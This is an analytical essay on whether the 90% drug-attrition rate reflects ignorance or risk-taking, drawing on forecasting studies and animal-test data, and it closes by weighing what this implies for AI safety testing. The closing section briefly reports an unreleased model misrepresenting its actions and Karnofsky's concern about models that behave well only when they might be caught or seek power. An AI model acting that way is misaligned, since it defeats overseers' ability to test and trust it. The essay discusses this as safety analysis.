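In Arrowsmith's Phase II data, 16 of the 25 drugs that companies dropped for strategic reasons acted on targets already known to matter in the disease, so those 16 did not rely on an unproven biological idea. Similar drugs may have been further ahead in development, in which case the companies had misjudged their rivals or the market more than the biology.

The earlier break-even example shows why the label is hard to interpret. A drug about to enter Phase II had a 14.1% chance of approval and needed only 8% to be worth continuing. If a rival's drug halves its value, the break-even chance rises to 16% and the company should stop, though it has learned nothing about its own drug. It should also stop if the value stays the same but disappointing Phase I results cut the chance of approval to 7%. The company could announce either decision as a change in priorities.

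## What happened when prediction or incentives changed

Changes in attrition over time reveal more about its cause than companies' stated reasons for dropping drugs, which don't show what the companies expected when they began testing. If ignorance drives attrition, attrition should fall when developers get better at predicting what drugs do in people. If willingness to take risks drives it, attrition should change when companies start rewarding different decisions, even if the science stays the same. Nobody has tested either prediction in a clean experiment, but a few cases come fairly close.

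### Solving the pharmacokinetic problem

Pharmacokinetic problems caused about 40% of attrition in 1991 but less than 10% in 2000, according to Kola and Landis's *Can the pharmaceutical industry reduce attrition rates?* (2004), the source of the figures Groenen cited. Drug Discovery Trends' *Tracking drug safety from the ground up* gives similar figures and attributes the fall to better laboratory and animal tests, which let developers predict these failures.

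Yet total attrition did not fall. According to GEN (2009), a biotechnology magazine, Kola and Landis found that the ten largest companies won approval for 11% of the drugs they tested in people. In Filipova and colleagues' collection, mean attrition was slightly higher in the 2000s than in the 1990s.

In the earlier example, completely solving the pharmacokinetic problem lowered attrition only from 90% to 84%. Preventing three-quarters of those failures, roughly what Kola and Landis's figures suggest, would lower it to about 86%. Published estimates of attrition for a single decade differ by more than that, so a real gain of this size could fail to show up in them.

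If attrition really did stay at 90%, the success rate among drugs without pharmacokinetic problems must have dropped, from 16% to 11% in the example. One possible reason is that drugs with better pharmacokinetics still had other faults and failed because of those instead. MHLW's *開発候補化合物の開発中止理由* (2009), a slide from Japan's health ministry on why companies drop candidates, shows safety causing a growing share of failures between 1991 and 2000. That share could have grown even if no drug had become more dangerous, because when one cause shrinks from 40% of failures to 10%, the combined share of all the others grows from 60% to 90%.

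The other possibility is that companies took on harder diseases. In *The Endless Frontier?*, Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 45,000 projects from 1990 to 2017 and found a shift towards diseases with high risks and high rewards, as the risk-appetite reading predicts. However, they place this shift in the most recent decade, when the pharmacokinetic problem was already largely solved, and they found that research productivity was recovering at the same time.

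The figures may also not cover clinical failures, because Drug Discovery Trends describes them as preclinical. If most of the improvement came before Phase I, there was little reason to expect clinical attrition to fall. The case is still evidence against a simple version of the ignorance view, in which solving a problem that causes 40% of failures removes 40% of failures. It is only weak evidence that failure rates reflect willingness to take risks, since nobody has shown that companies responded to better chemistry by choosing riskier drugs.

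### Targets with genetic support

Human genetics can help predict whether a drug's target matters in a disease. If people who inherit a less active version of a gene rarely get a certain disease, that is rough evidence from humans that a drug blocking the gene's protein might prevent it.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested how well genetic evidence predicts clinical success. They took drug programmes added to a commercial database since 2000, reduced them to 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease, and compared these with 81,939 known links between genes and human traits. They counted a pair as genetically supported if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of only 7.3% of the pairs.

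Pairs of drug targets and diseases with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from Phase I to the market. They were 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from a catalogue of diseases caused by single genes, where researchers can be surest they have the right gene. In most disease areas, the advantage was largest in Phases II and III and smallest in Phase I. That makes sense, because genetic evidence concerns whether the target matters in the disease, which companies find out in the later phases.

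Minikel and colleagues checked whether supported targets are simply easier to make drugs for. They looked at 1,147 targets that had reached human trials and had genetic support for at least one disease. They compared the diseases in which companies had tried each drug, allowing for the furthest stage the drug ever reached. The odds of reaching a later stage were 82% higher in diseases with genetic support.

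Companies had already chosen to test every drug in the main comparison in people. If they had known about the genetic evidence and made full use of it, they would have required stronger evidence of other kinds for drugs without genetic support, and the gap in success rates should have narrowed. The remaining gap does not establish that they neglected useful information, because it is a difference between averages and has the same weakness as the outcome test for police searches. A company might accept any drug with at least a 5% chance of success. If its supported drugs were spread evenly from 5% to 27% and its unsupported ones from 5% to 7%, the supported drugs would succeed about 2.7 times as often, even though the company had made no mistake.

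The better argument for the ignorance reading is that researchers discovered most of the genetic support only after the drug programmes had begun, so companies could not have used it. Their drugs differed in a very important way that nobody could yet see. The later discoveries also show that research could reduce some of this ignorance.

Companies may also have neglected evidence they did have. Among the 1,147 targets, they put 17 times as much effort into diseases without genetic support as into diseases with it. Genetic evidence supported 4.8% of programmes still in trials, barely more than the 4.2% of abandoned ones. Delay explains some of this, since programmes that started from a genetic discovery took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial. Most genetic links also don't lead to drugs. Before 2020, large genetic surveys had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes. Excluding drugs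 backed by stronger genetic evidence, only one of those genes was the target of a marketed diabetes drug.

Genetic support would currently do little to reduce the industry's failure rate. With Chancellor's overall success rate of 6.7%, a 2.6-fold advantage means about 16% of supported programmes succeed, compared with 6% of the rest. Because so few programmes have support, a forecaster who knew only whether each one had it would reach an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than chance.

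It is also unclear how well the advantage holds for drugs that companies choose because of genetics. The review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes this objection to the earlier studies, which worked backwards from known outcomes. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) partly answers it by testing whether genetic evidence predicted later successes. It did for diseases caused by single genes, but the question remains open for common diseases, where most of the new evidence is.

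### AstraZeneca's five Rs

AstraZeneca changed its predictions and its decisions at the same time. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline*, a review of the company's 2005–2010 projects, led to a five-part framework for checking whether a project had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Nomination is the point before human trials when a company picks a molecule to develop. The share of AstraZeneca's nominated candidates that reached the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) compares the 19% with an industry average of 6%.

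A candidate nominated in 2012 would not normally have finished Phase III by 2016, so the 19% must combine the pass rates of different drugs at different stages, as the industry figures from Biomedtracker do. A company that starts below average can also expect some improvement from luck alone, but luck is very unlikely to produce an almost fivefold increase.

PharmaTimes does not give the number of projects, but it reports that the number of molecules under investigation dropped sharply while the number entering Phase III stayed the same. A company needs 100 candidates to get four through Phase III at a 4% success rate, but only 21 at 19%. If AstraZeneca got as many drugs through as before, these rates suggest it cut its candidates by nearly four-fifths.

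A stricter threshold alone does not usually work so well. When the hypothetical Company A tightened its threshold, it lost good drugs along with bad ones because it could not tell them apart. AstraZeneca must have had some idea which candidates to drop, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it had learned to spot the weak ones or could do so all along.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Da Rin and colleagues quote AstraZeneca's finding that five of the 28 projects that failed in Phase II for lack of efficacy had entered the phase on weak clinical evidence. The company suspected that teams had pushed drugs forward to meet yearly goals for the number of projects. Pfizer reviewed its own record and found that many programmes had reached Phase II without good evidence of how strongly the drug acted on its target, so when one failed, the team could not tell whether the problem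 was the drug or the target. Companies like these can lower their failure rates by not funding trials of drugs they already have reason to doubt, even if they learn no new biology.

AstraZeneca may also have chosen easier problems. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the company's data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and argues that less explored areas would be a better test. If the company moved towards familiar biology, its base rate would have risen, and so would its success rate, even with the same tests and the same threshold.

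*Big Pharma Productivity Frameworks* (2022), an article comparing several companies' reforms, gives a later success rate of 23% for AstraZeneca and an industry average of 14%. If this average is comparable with the earlier one, AstraZeneca's success rate went from about three times the industry average to 1.6 times, and its competitors shared much of the improvement since 2010. The averages may not be comparable, since Chancellor's data show the industry's success rate falling. Companies also choose whether to publish such results. IQVIA's *A new look at R&D productivity* presents case studies of Pfizer, Lilly and AstraZeneca as companies that have reported impressive outcomes, but a company whose reforms had failed would have had little reason to report them.

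The AstraZeneca case is good evidence that a company can greatly lower its attrition by changing how it selects drug candidates, which counts against the view that the state of biology alone dictates a 90% failure rate. But the reform mainly saved money. PharmaTimes reports that the number of molecules coming out at the end of the process had not risen, and raises the concern that stricter selection leaves less room for lucky discoveries. One estimate from 2012 is that such discoveries played a role in 24% of marketed drugs.

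### Small firms with one drug

*Organizational Scope and Investment*, by Guedj and Scharfstein, looks at incentives more directly. Because a firm with a single drug may have to close if it abandons that drug, they expected small firms to continue with drugs that large firms would drop. They expected this especially of small firms with enough cash to continue without asking investors for more, so they split the small firms in their cancer study into those with more than $30 million in cash and those with less.

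| | Established firms | Small firms, less cash | Small firms, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |
| Phase III entries as a share of Phase I drugs | 15.8% | 12.7% | 2.4% |

Small firms as a group advanced 61.4% of their drugs to Phase II, but 13.6% of those went on to Phase III. Tumours shrank in about 6% of their Phase II patients, compared with 12% at established firms. By the end of the study, regulators had approved 6% of the small firms' drugs and 15% of the established firms'.

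Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that the small firms were gambling on drugs that would be worth more if they worked. The small firms' drugs were not noticeably more novel, and adjusting for novelty and market size barely changed the gap in Phase I. The drugs that small firms launched earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, compared with $99.7 million for established firms. That comparison includes only seven launches by small firms, and a company without an experienced sales force may sell less of an equally good drug.

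So incentives probably do affect failure rates. But while defenders of high attrition describe companies that accept long odds because the prize is large enough, Guedj and Scharfstein describe managers who accept them because they would lose their jobs or the value of their expertise if the project stopped. Guedj and Scharfstein also admit that their model would predict the same behavior from over-optimistic managers. A manager who sincerely overrates the firm's only drug will continue when others would stop, and such poor calibration is a form of ignorance.

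The last row of the table is hard to explain by thresholds alone. If small firms had equally good drugs, judged them equally well and used a lower threshold, they would have advanced every drug that established firms would have, plus some weaker ones. At least as large a share of their original drugs should then have reached Phase III, but only eight of 96 did, compared with 22 of 139 at established firms. A similar pattern among radiologists, where those who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, pointed to a difference in skill. The small firms may have started with worse drugs, been worse at interpreting Phase I results, or struggled to pay for Phase III. Some of the gap may also be chance, since only 30 drugs reached Phase III.

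Other economists had seen a similar pattern in the wider industry and attributed it to experience, since companies that have run many trials may run them better. It is hard to separate experience from incentives by comparing different firms. Tracking the same firms as their incentives changed would be more convincing.

### Bonuses for moving drugs forward

Da Rin and colleagues studied 42 of the largest drug companies and 3,802 projects between 2006 and 2020. The share of these companies that tied some of their executives' pay to research goals, such as the number of drugs moved into the next phase, rose from about 14% in 2000 to 69% by 2020. These goals determined about a quarter of variable pay at the companies that used them.

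The study compared drugs that companies had invented themselves with drugs they had licensed from others. Licensed drugs serve as a rough control group, because a company examines a drug closely before licensing it and usually has to pay the inventor each time the drug advances. After companies introduced the bonuses, their own drugs did worse in Phase II relative to the licensed ones, whose success rates stayed about the same. The gap showed no clear trend beforehand, which makes it less likely that companies introduced bonuses because their own drugs were already getting worse.

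The number of in-house projects also grew, by about one after four years and two after nine. The median company had six. Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK, had said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression," and the growth does suggest that managers kept drugs they would once have dropped.

The effect appeared in Phase II but not reliably elsewhere. Da Rin and colleagues think this is because research teams know much more than their superiors about a drug that is about to enter Phase II. Before Phase I, everyone sees fairly standard animal data, and Phase III trials are so expensive that senior managers examine the evidence closely before they begin. If this explanation is right, the people who recommended some of the failed Phase II trials had information that the drug was weak, and their pay gave them a reason not to act on it.

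This is the best evidence that incentives can raise attrition while the science stays the same, and it confirms the general idea behind Guedj and Scharfstein's study in much larger companies. But companies chose when to introduce the bonuses, and they may have changed their research strategy at the same time in ways that affected only their own drugs. The bonuses also can't explain most attrition, which was already high before bonuses became common.

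### Drugs developed with AI

The newest change in prediction is the use of AI to find targets and design molecules. In IQVIA's 2026 comparison, 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I over the latest three years. Roland calls this a substantial advantage over programmes at similar companies that did not use AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few AI-enabled programmes had completed Phase III to compare.

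A high Phase I pass rate can reflect a company's eagerness to show progress rather than the quality of its drugs. The cash-rich small firms in Guedj and Scharfstein's study passed 75.6% of their drugs in Phase I, but only one of those 31 drugs went on to Phase III. AI companies may be just as eager to show progress. Roland reasonably replies that if they were merely pushing weak drugs through Phase I, their Phase II pass rate should have been lower than everyone else's. At Chancellor's industry rates, 13% of programmes entering Phase I also get through Phase II. With a 75% pass rate in Phase I and the industry's rate in Phase II, 21% would.

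This reply depends on a sample that Roland calls "relatively small", because IQVIA included only programmes whose use of AI it could verify. He doesn't give its size. If it contained 20 programmes, a 75% pass rate would be compatible with a true rate between about 53% and 89%. Even fewer would have finished Phase II, so a real drop in the pass rate there could easily go unnoticed.

The programmes were also not a random selection. Most used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, and such targets may be safer to begin with. Roland says the comparison group came from companies of the same type and size, but does not mention matching the programmes by disease or by how well researchers understood the target. Companies built around AI may also differ from other small companies in funding and talent.

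If the advantage is real, it supports the view that failure rates measure ignorance in one part of drug development. The advantage appeared in Phase I, where better-designed molecules should help most because that phase mainly tests the molecule. A company could become very good at designing molecules and still see most of them fail in Phase II, much as the industry did after it solved its pharmacokinetic problem.

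## How well trial results can be forecast

A more direct way to measure ignorance is to ask people how probable it is that a trial will succeed before its results are known, then compare their forecasts with the outcome. Jonathan Kimmelman, Daniel Benjamin and their co-workers have done this in several studies. They use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of success scores 0.04 if the trial succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

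A forecaster who gives every trial a 50% chance of success gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the overall success rate can often do better. If 30% of trials succeed, forecasting 30% for every trial scores 0.21.

### Investigators and their own trials

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials. The 740 who replied each gave a probability that their trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome. By June 2019, 104 of the trials had results. The average forecast was 59.6%, but only 43.3% of those trials succeeded. The investigators' Brier score was 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting 48.3% for every trial, a figure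 the researchers took from historical success rates, would have scored about the same.

The investigators were better at ranking their trials. Their AUC was 0.76, which means that about three times in four, a trial that succeeded had a higher forecast than one that failed. Their Brier score suffered because they were overconfident. By the researchers' measure, poor calibration added 0.064 to it. With the same ranking and well-calibrated probabilities, the investigators would have scored about 0.19. This estimate is flattering because it corrects their forecasts with hindsight, but it suggests that they knew more than their raw score implies.

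Some of the overconfidence is evident from how trials are designed. Researchers often give a trial an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they expect, if it is real. Even an investigator who was certain of that benefit should therefore rarely have put the chance of success above 80%, but 22% of the forecasts were 90% or higher.

Of the 104 investigators, 16 gave their own trial a 10% chance of success or less. They may have knowingly run trials that were unlikely to succeed, as we would expect if failure rates reflect willingness to take risks, or they may have answered carelessly. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and five in six people invited did not reply.

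Investigators were much worse at predicting whether they could run the trial as planned. On average, they gave their trials a 72% chance of finishing on time, and 13% of the trials did. Their Brier score for that question was 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

### Experts judging other people's trials

Outside experts have less reason to be optimistic. In The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, Kimmelman said that oncologists in one of his group's studies would have done better to abstain from forecasting. In that study, 137 specialists in genitourinary, lung or colorectal cancer made forecasts for five trials in their own field. On average they forecast a 34% chance of success, close to the 40% of trials in the study that succeeded, but they could not tell which trials those would be.

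| Forecasters | Trials with results | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead investigators, on their own trials | 104 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Oncologists | 5 in each of 3 specialties | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Cancer specialists without training | 25 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Cancer specialists with training | 25 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

The oncologists' forecasts varied from trial to trial in ways unrelated to the results, so they scored worse than if they had forecast 50% every time. An algorithm that used historical success rates scored 0.19 on the same trials. But each oncologist judged only five trials, so one or two surprising results could give a competent forecaster a poor score.

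The last two rows come from a larger study with more encouraging results, *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023), which collected 1,217 forecasts from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. Half of the specialists first practised on five finished trials and learned how accurate they had been, but this made no detectable difference. Both groups were well calibrated and did better than a constant forecast of 50%. Doing better than 50% is weak evidence of skill, because a constant forecast of 30% would also score 0.21 if 30% of the trials succeeded. Their AUC is stronger evidence, because a constant forecast cannot rank one trial above another.

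*Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020) tested whether averaging experts' forecasts makes them more accurate. It collected forecasts from 71 neurology experts on three trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and ALS. The averaged forecast was about as accurate as a deliberately noncommittal one for multiple sclerosis and ALS, and much worse for stroke. Averaging cancels out individual errors but can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share. Researchers working on the trials were no more accurate than independent experts, which is weak evidence that inside knowledge adds little.

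Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023) reviewed five such studies in *Predicting clinical trial results*. They concluded that individual experts are often uninformative, but that their forecasts often contain a "signal", especially in aggregate. That seems fair, and the signal is probably stronger than the oncologists' AUC of 0.52 suggests.

### Why the tested trials are hard to call

These studies may understate what experts know, because the trials are a selected group. Under the ethical rule that London and Kimmelman defend, researchers run randomised trials only when experts are unsure of the result. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Medical research*, found that over several decades new treatments beat standard ones just over half the time, which is consistent with researchers following that rule.

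The hypothetical Company B shows how large this effect can be. Its predictor had an AUC of 0.89 across all 1,000 of its candidates. Under its stricter threshold, it tested 55% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones. Among those 75 drugs, the same predictor would have an AUC of only about 0.72, because the company had already removed the obvious failures. Experts with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 on real trials could therefore be much better at judging the whole pool of candidates, or they could be mediocre at both. We can't tell which from forecasts for tested drugs alone.

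### Statistical models

Statistical models can use far more past trials than any expert remembers. Andrew Lo, Kien Wei Siah and Chi Heem Wong trained models on several thousand drug-disease pairs from 2003 to 2015, with more than 140 features for each pair. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025), which presents a newer model, gives the earlier models' AUC as 0.78 for drugs that had finished Phase II and 0.81 for those that had finished Phase III.

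These numbers look slightly better than the experts', but they come from an easier task. Lo, Siah and Wong predicted eventual approval, and their most useful features included the results of completed trials and how quickly those trials had recruited patients. A company would have that information about Phase II when deciding whether to pay for Phase III, but not when deciding whether to start Phase II. The researchers also trained models on successive five-year windows to predict later outcomes, which is closer to how a company would use them.

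The highest figure that *Statistical NLP* reports is an AUC of 0.88, for inClinico, a system from the AI drug company Insilico Medicine that predicts whether a drug will move from Phase II to Phase III. That move depends partly on the sponsor's decision, so a model could do well by learning which companies tend to continue to Phase III. Insilico also published dated forecasts for several trials before their results came out, and 79% of the forecasts for trials that reported results were correct. This is the right kind of test, but at Chancellor's Phase II pass rate of 28%, someone who always predicted failure would be right 72% of the time.

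The newer model in *Statistical NLP* uses BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, to predict outcomes from descriptions of trials. It predicted outcomes better than the industry's average success rates did in every phase. In Phase II, its probabilities were closer to the result than the industry average was in 71% of trials.

But the industry average was easy to beat. Using it as the forecast for every Phase II trial gave a Brier score of 0.408, far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Using the dataset's own success rate gave 0.218. Together, the two scores imply that about 68% of the trials in the dataset succeeded, compared with an industry rate of roughly 25%. A model could therefore beat the industry average just by learning that most trials in this dataset succeed.

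The model's forecasts were closer to the result than a constant forecast of the dataset's success rate in 62% of Phase II trials and 48% of Phase III trials. This measure overstates skill when successes are common, because always forecasting 69% instead of 68% would come closer in every successful trial. The model's average scores were better than the constant forecast's in all three phases, which is stronger evidence of skill. BioBERT also learned from published medical abstracts, some of which may have reported the results of older trials in the dataset.

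### Language models that may remember the answer

Remembered results are a much more serious problem for large language models, which train on much of the internet. If a model trained in 2025 "predicts" the result of a 2022 trial, it may just be repeating a press release from its training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls this *temporal knowledge leakage*.

Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably stop it from using them. *TEMPO* (2026) tested this with share prices, salaries and court cases. When researchers told one model to use only information from before a certain date, it still cited later closing prices, and it ranked shares with an accuracy of 0.69. On share prices from after its training ended, its accuracy was just under 0.5. Restricting a search engine by date was also unreliable. In the salary test, the search returned details of the contracts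 the model was supposed to predict. Trial results leave similar traces online, though none of these tasks were medical.

Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, so a model's training data may also be skewed. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) predicts that language models will therefore overestimate trials' chances of success. It proposes giving several models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed trials, without the results, and comparing the models' probabilities with what happened. The test is sensible, but the results may already be in the models' training data. If the failures are included, the test could understate how much the models overestimate the chances of new trials.

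*CT Open* (2026) offers a better approach, a live competition designed to keep known results out of the test. The models receive a description of the trial, the drug's mechanism, the rules for enrolling patients, the treatment groups and the outcome researchers will measure. They must give probabilities that add up to one. These details are normally available before a trial starts, so a good score on trials whose results were not yet out would be hard to explain by memory, and would be much stronger evidence of forecasting skill than a high AUC on old trials.

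### What animal tests reveal about harm

To forecast harm rather than benefit, developers rely heavily on animal tests. Several studies have compared toxic effects in animals with those in people. In one of the most useful, the IQ Consortium, a group of drug companies, matched animal results with side effects in early human trials, organ by organ. Filipova and colleagues quote the study's main figures as a sensitivity of 48%, a specificity of 84%, a positive predictive value of 43% and a negative predictive value of 86%.

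Together, these figures imply that about 20% of the comparisons involved harm in people. In 1,000 comparisons, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Harm in people | No harm in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| No harm in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of human harms that also appeared in animals, 96 out of 200. *Specificity* is the share of cases without human harm in which the animals were also unharmed, 672 out of 800. The *positive predictive value* is the chance that a harm seen in animals will appear in people, 96 out of 224. The *negative predictive value* is the chance that a harm not seen in animals will also be absent in people, 672 out of 776.

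The negative predictive value is high partly because 80% of the comparisons showed no harm in people. The chance of harm in people falls from 20% to about 13% when the animal result is clean, and rises to 43% when it is bad. Always predicting no harm would be right in 80% of comparisons, while the animal results match the human ones in 76.8%, but it would miss every case of harm.

Some of the 128 apparent false alarms may also be warnings that worked. If a drug damages dogs' livers at a high dose, the developer can keep the human dose well below that level and monitor patients' livers. If no patient is then harmed, the comparison counts the dog result as a false alarm.

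Filipova and colleagues also cite an older study by Olson and co-workers, who found a concordance of 71%. That is higher than the IQ Consortium's 48%, but Olson's team started from toxic effects already seen in people and looked for the same effects in animals. The 71% is therefore a form of sensitivity and does not measure how often animal tests raise false alarms. Non-rodents such as dogs and monkeys showed 63% of the human effects, and rodents showed 43%. Together they showed 71%, so rodents added only eight percentage points to the non-rodent figure.

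Neither study includes drugs that developers abandoned because of their animal results. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons left out another 100 for drugs that harmed animals so badly that no human trial followed. If 80 of those drugs would have harmed people, the true sensitivity is 63% and the specificity is 82%. If only 20 would have, the sensitivity is 53% and the specificity is 76%. In the first case, the animal tests would look better than they do in the published figures. In the second, they would have led developers to abandon many drugs that people could have taken safely.

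New laboratory tests need the same caution. Ewart and colleagues reported good results for Liver-Chips, but those results cover only one organ and came from 27 benchmark drugs whose effects on the liver researchers already knew.

### Why a safe drug may still not work

Before a first human trial, an animal study that finds no toxicity helps the developer choose a starting dose that is unlikely to cause serious harm. It provides almost no evidence about whether the drug will help patients, because a sugar pill would also pass every toxicity test.

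Developers also test for benefit in animals, but those results help little in ranking the drugs that reach patients. Most of these drugs got that far partly because they looked promising in animals, so the ones that fail in patients usually had promising animal results too. The animal's disease may also differ from the human one in ways that affect a drug's benefits more than its toxicity. Sueur reports that decades of animal research on traumatic brain injury have not produced a drug that reduces deaths in people. He also lists several kinds of stomach cancer drug that worked in animals but did not improve patients' outcomes.

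Animal tests are less useful for predicting harms that appear later. Filipova and colleagues cite a study in which animal tests had identified only 19% of serious side effects found after drugs went on sale. Many of these harms are too rare to show up in a study of a few dozen animals, and often too rare to show up in the trials.

### What the sponsors believed

We can't tell from a forecasting model, even an accurate one, whether a failure surprised the sponsor. Suppose a model correctly gives one drug a 40% chance of success and another an 8% chance. A company that had the same estimates and tested any drug with at least a 5% chance would test both. Or the company might have unpublished data that put the second drug's chance at 2%, in which case the outside forecaster lacked information that the company had.

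Companies may also overlook information they could have used. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* (Kimmelman and London, 2011) argues that people who assess a new treatment rely too narrowly on animal and human studies of that treatment, a habit the paper calls "evidential conservatism". A reviewer with a wider view might ask how often similar treatments had failed after equally good early results.

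Benjamin and colleagues' survey comes closer to sponsors' own estimates than a survey of outsiders, but only 15 of the 104 trials were purely commercial, and only 15 tested drugs that the FDA had not yet approved. An investigator's forecast may also differ from that of the executive who pays for the trial.

Trial plans are poor evidence of what investigators expected. If a plan assumes a large benefit, the investigators may have been too hopeful or, as Benjamin and colleagues point out, they may have known they couldn't recruit enough patients to detect a smaller one.

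If company scientists exaggerated as much as these investigators did, a drug they gave a 5% chance would really have about a 3.6% chance. Executives would then be taking more risk than they intended, like those at Company B, whose scientists were over-optimistic. This is a rough guess, because overconfidence about trials with a 60% chance may not carry over to drugs with much lower odds.

### Benefit and harm compared

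In the larger studies of expert forecasts of benefit, AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.76, which is 40% to 52% of the way from chance (0.5) to perfection (1). The models that reached 0.78 or more used extra information or predicted something slightly different. These results are inconsistent with the strongest version of the ignorance reading, in which developers might as well choose at random. But the forecasts were far enough from perfect that many failures may have been impossible to pick out in advance.

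The IQ Consortium's figures give an AUC of 0.66 for predicting harm, about a third of the way from chance to perfection. The AUC of a yes-or-no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. This result doesn't prove that harm is harder to predict than benefit, because the figure is based only on animal results and doesn't distinguish mild effects from severe ones. A toxicologist would also consider the dose and the drug's chemistry. Benjamin and colleagues asked investigators to forecast severe side effects in their own trials, which would have allowed a fairer comparison, but left out the answers because trials report such effects too inconsistently.

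## Which conclusions about AI the drug figures support

Drug developers can rank their candidates by likely harm and benefit somewhat better than chance. One has to decide what in AI corresponds to a drug before applying that finding or the ninety percent figure to AI. Most writers who compare the two fields focus on how regulators approve drugs and say little about how often drugs fail.

### Published comparisons

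Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares AI safety research to studying human medicine with only lab mice to experiment on. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, he worries that the AI systems available to study are too weak to deceive and manipulate people as later ones might. He expected this problem to be temporary, and it has already eased because researchers now have some deception to study, though not in systems far more capable than people. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an unreleased model was more likely than earlier products to misrepresent its actions, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

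Karnofsky doesn't mention attrition, and in a footnote he uses drugs as an example of a field where testing works, although his discussion of mice makes him sound like a supporter of the ignorance reading. He writes that drugs go from the test tube to animals to people, and that the results at each stage are "reasonably predictive" of the next. That is generous, since in Chancellor's data only 28% of the programmes that enter Phase II pass it. The footnote is defensible, because passing a stage can greatly improve a drug's odds even if the drug will still probably fail, but it could mislead readers about how most drugs fare.

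Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants AI companies to convince a regulator like the FDA that their models are safe before releasing them. In an interview quoted in Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*, he compares releasing models first and leaving lawsuits for later to the handling of thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar proposal in a statement to the US Senate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) cites the "approval gates" at which drug developers must prove their case. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* cites the internal documents that drug developers must hand over.

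These proposals assume that tests predict something about what happens after release. The Future of Life Institute makes this assumption clear in an article, where it says that society accepts drugs nobody completely understands because companies have to test them thoroughly first.

Other writers think comparing AI to drugs is misleading. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that a pill has a specific use, whereas an AI model is a general-purpose tool that may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist, doubts that drug-style approval would suit the most advanced models if regulators applied it simplistically. The regulated product is hard to define, and its harms may spread and may be too uncertain to assign probabilities to. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) considers the comparison useful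 but warns that a drug has a stable chemical composition, while an AI system changes with its updates and its surroundings.

### The argument from attrition

None of these writers cites the attrition rate, and it is hard to find a prominent one who does. Without a well-known author to quote, the argument might go like this:

1. Experts study drug candidates for years before giving them to people, and they have strong financial reasons to predict well, yet nine in ten candidates fail.
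2. Experts are therefore bad at predicting what an intervention will do in a complex system.
3. Releasing an advanced AI system into society is an intervention in a system at least as complex as the body.
4. AI developers will therefore be bad at predicting what their systems do.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a company that predicts well but tests many long shots can fail as often as one that predicts badly. The third claim is ambiguous, because the "intervention" could be the AI model or a method for making the model safe.

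### If the AI model is the drug

Most people who compare AI to drugs probably have in mind a company that trains, tests and releases a model, much as a drug company develops and sells a drug. A model that deceives its users or breaks into other people's computers is then like a drug that injures patients, so the relevant number is the rate of safety failures.

The share of drugs that fail for safety is much lower than 90%. Among the late-stage drugs that Hwang and colleagues followed, 9% failed for safety. For all drugs entering Phase I, the earlier rough estimates imply about 24% to 40%, depending on how many Phase I failures are due to safety.

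Even these rates count only drugs that companies dropped, whereas a released AI model is more like an approved drug. If an AI company trained ten models, found dangerous behaviour in nine and released the tenth, its attrition rate would be 90%, but the public would mainly want to know about the tenth. The drug evidence more relevant to that model is the study in which animal tests had identified only 19% of the serious side effects discovered after drugs went on sale.

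AI may also be harder to test than drugs, because a model might detect that it is being tested and a drug can't. Karnofsky compares Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who hid his doping throughout his winning years, with a model that behaves well only when it might be caught. Karnofsky also asks how a model would behave once it had a real opportunity to take power from people, which nobody can safely test. Drug trials have neither problem, so a low rate of safety failures among drugs would not be very reassuring about AI.

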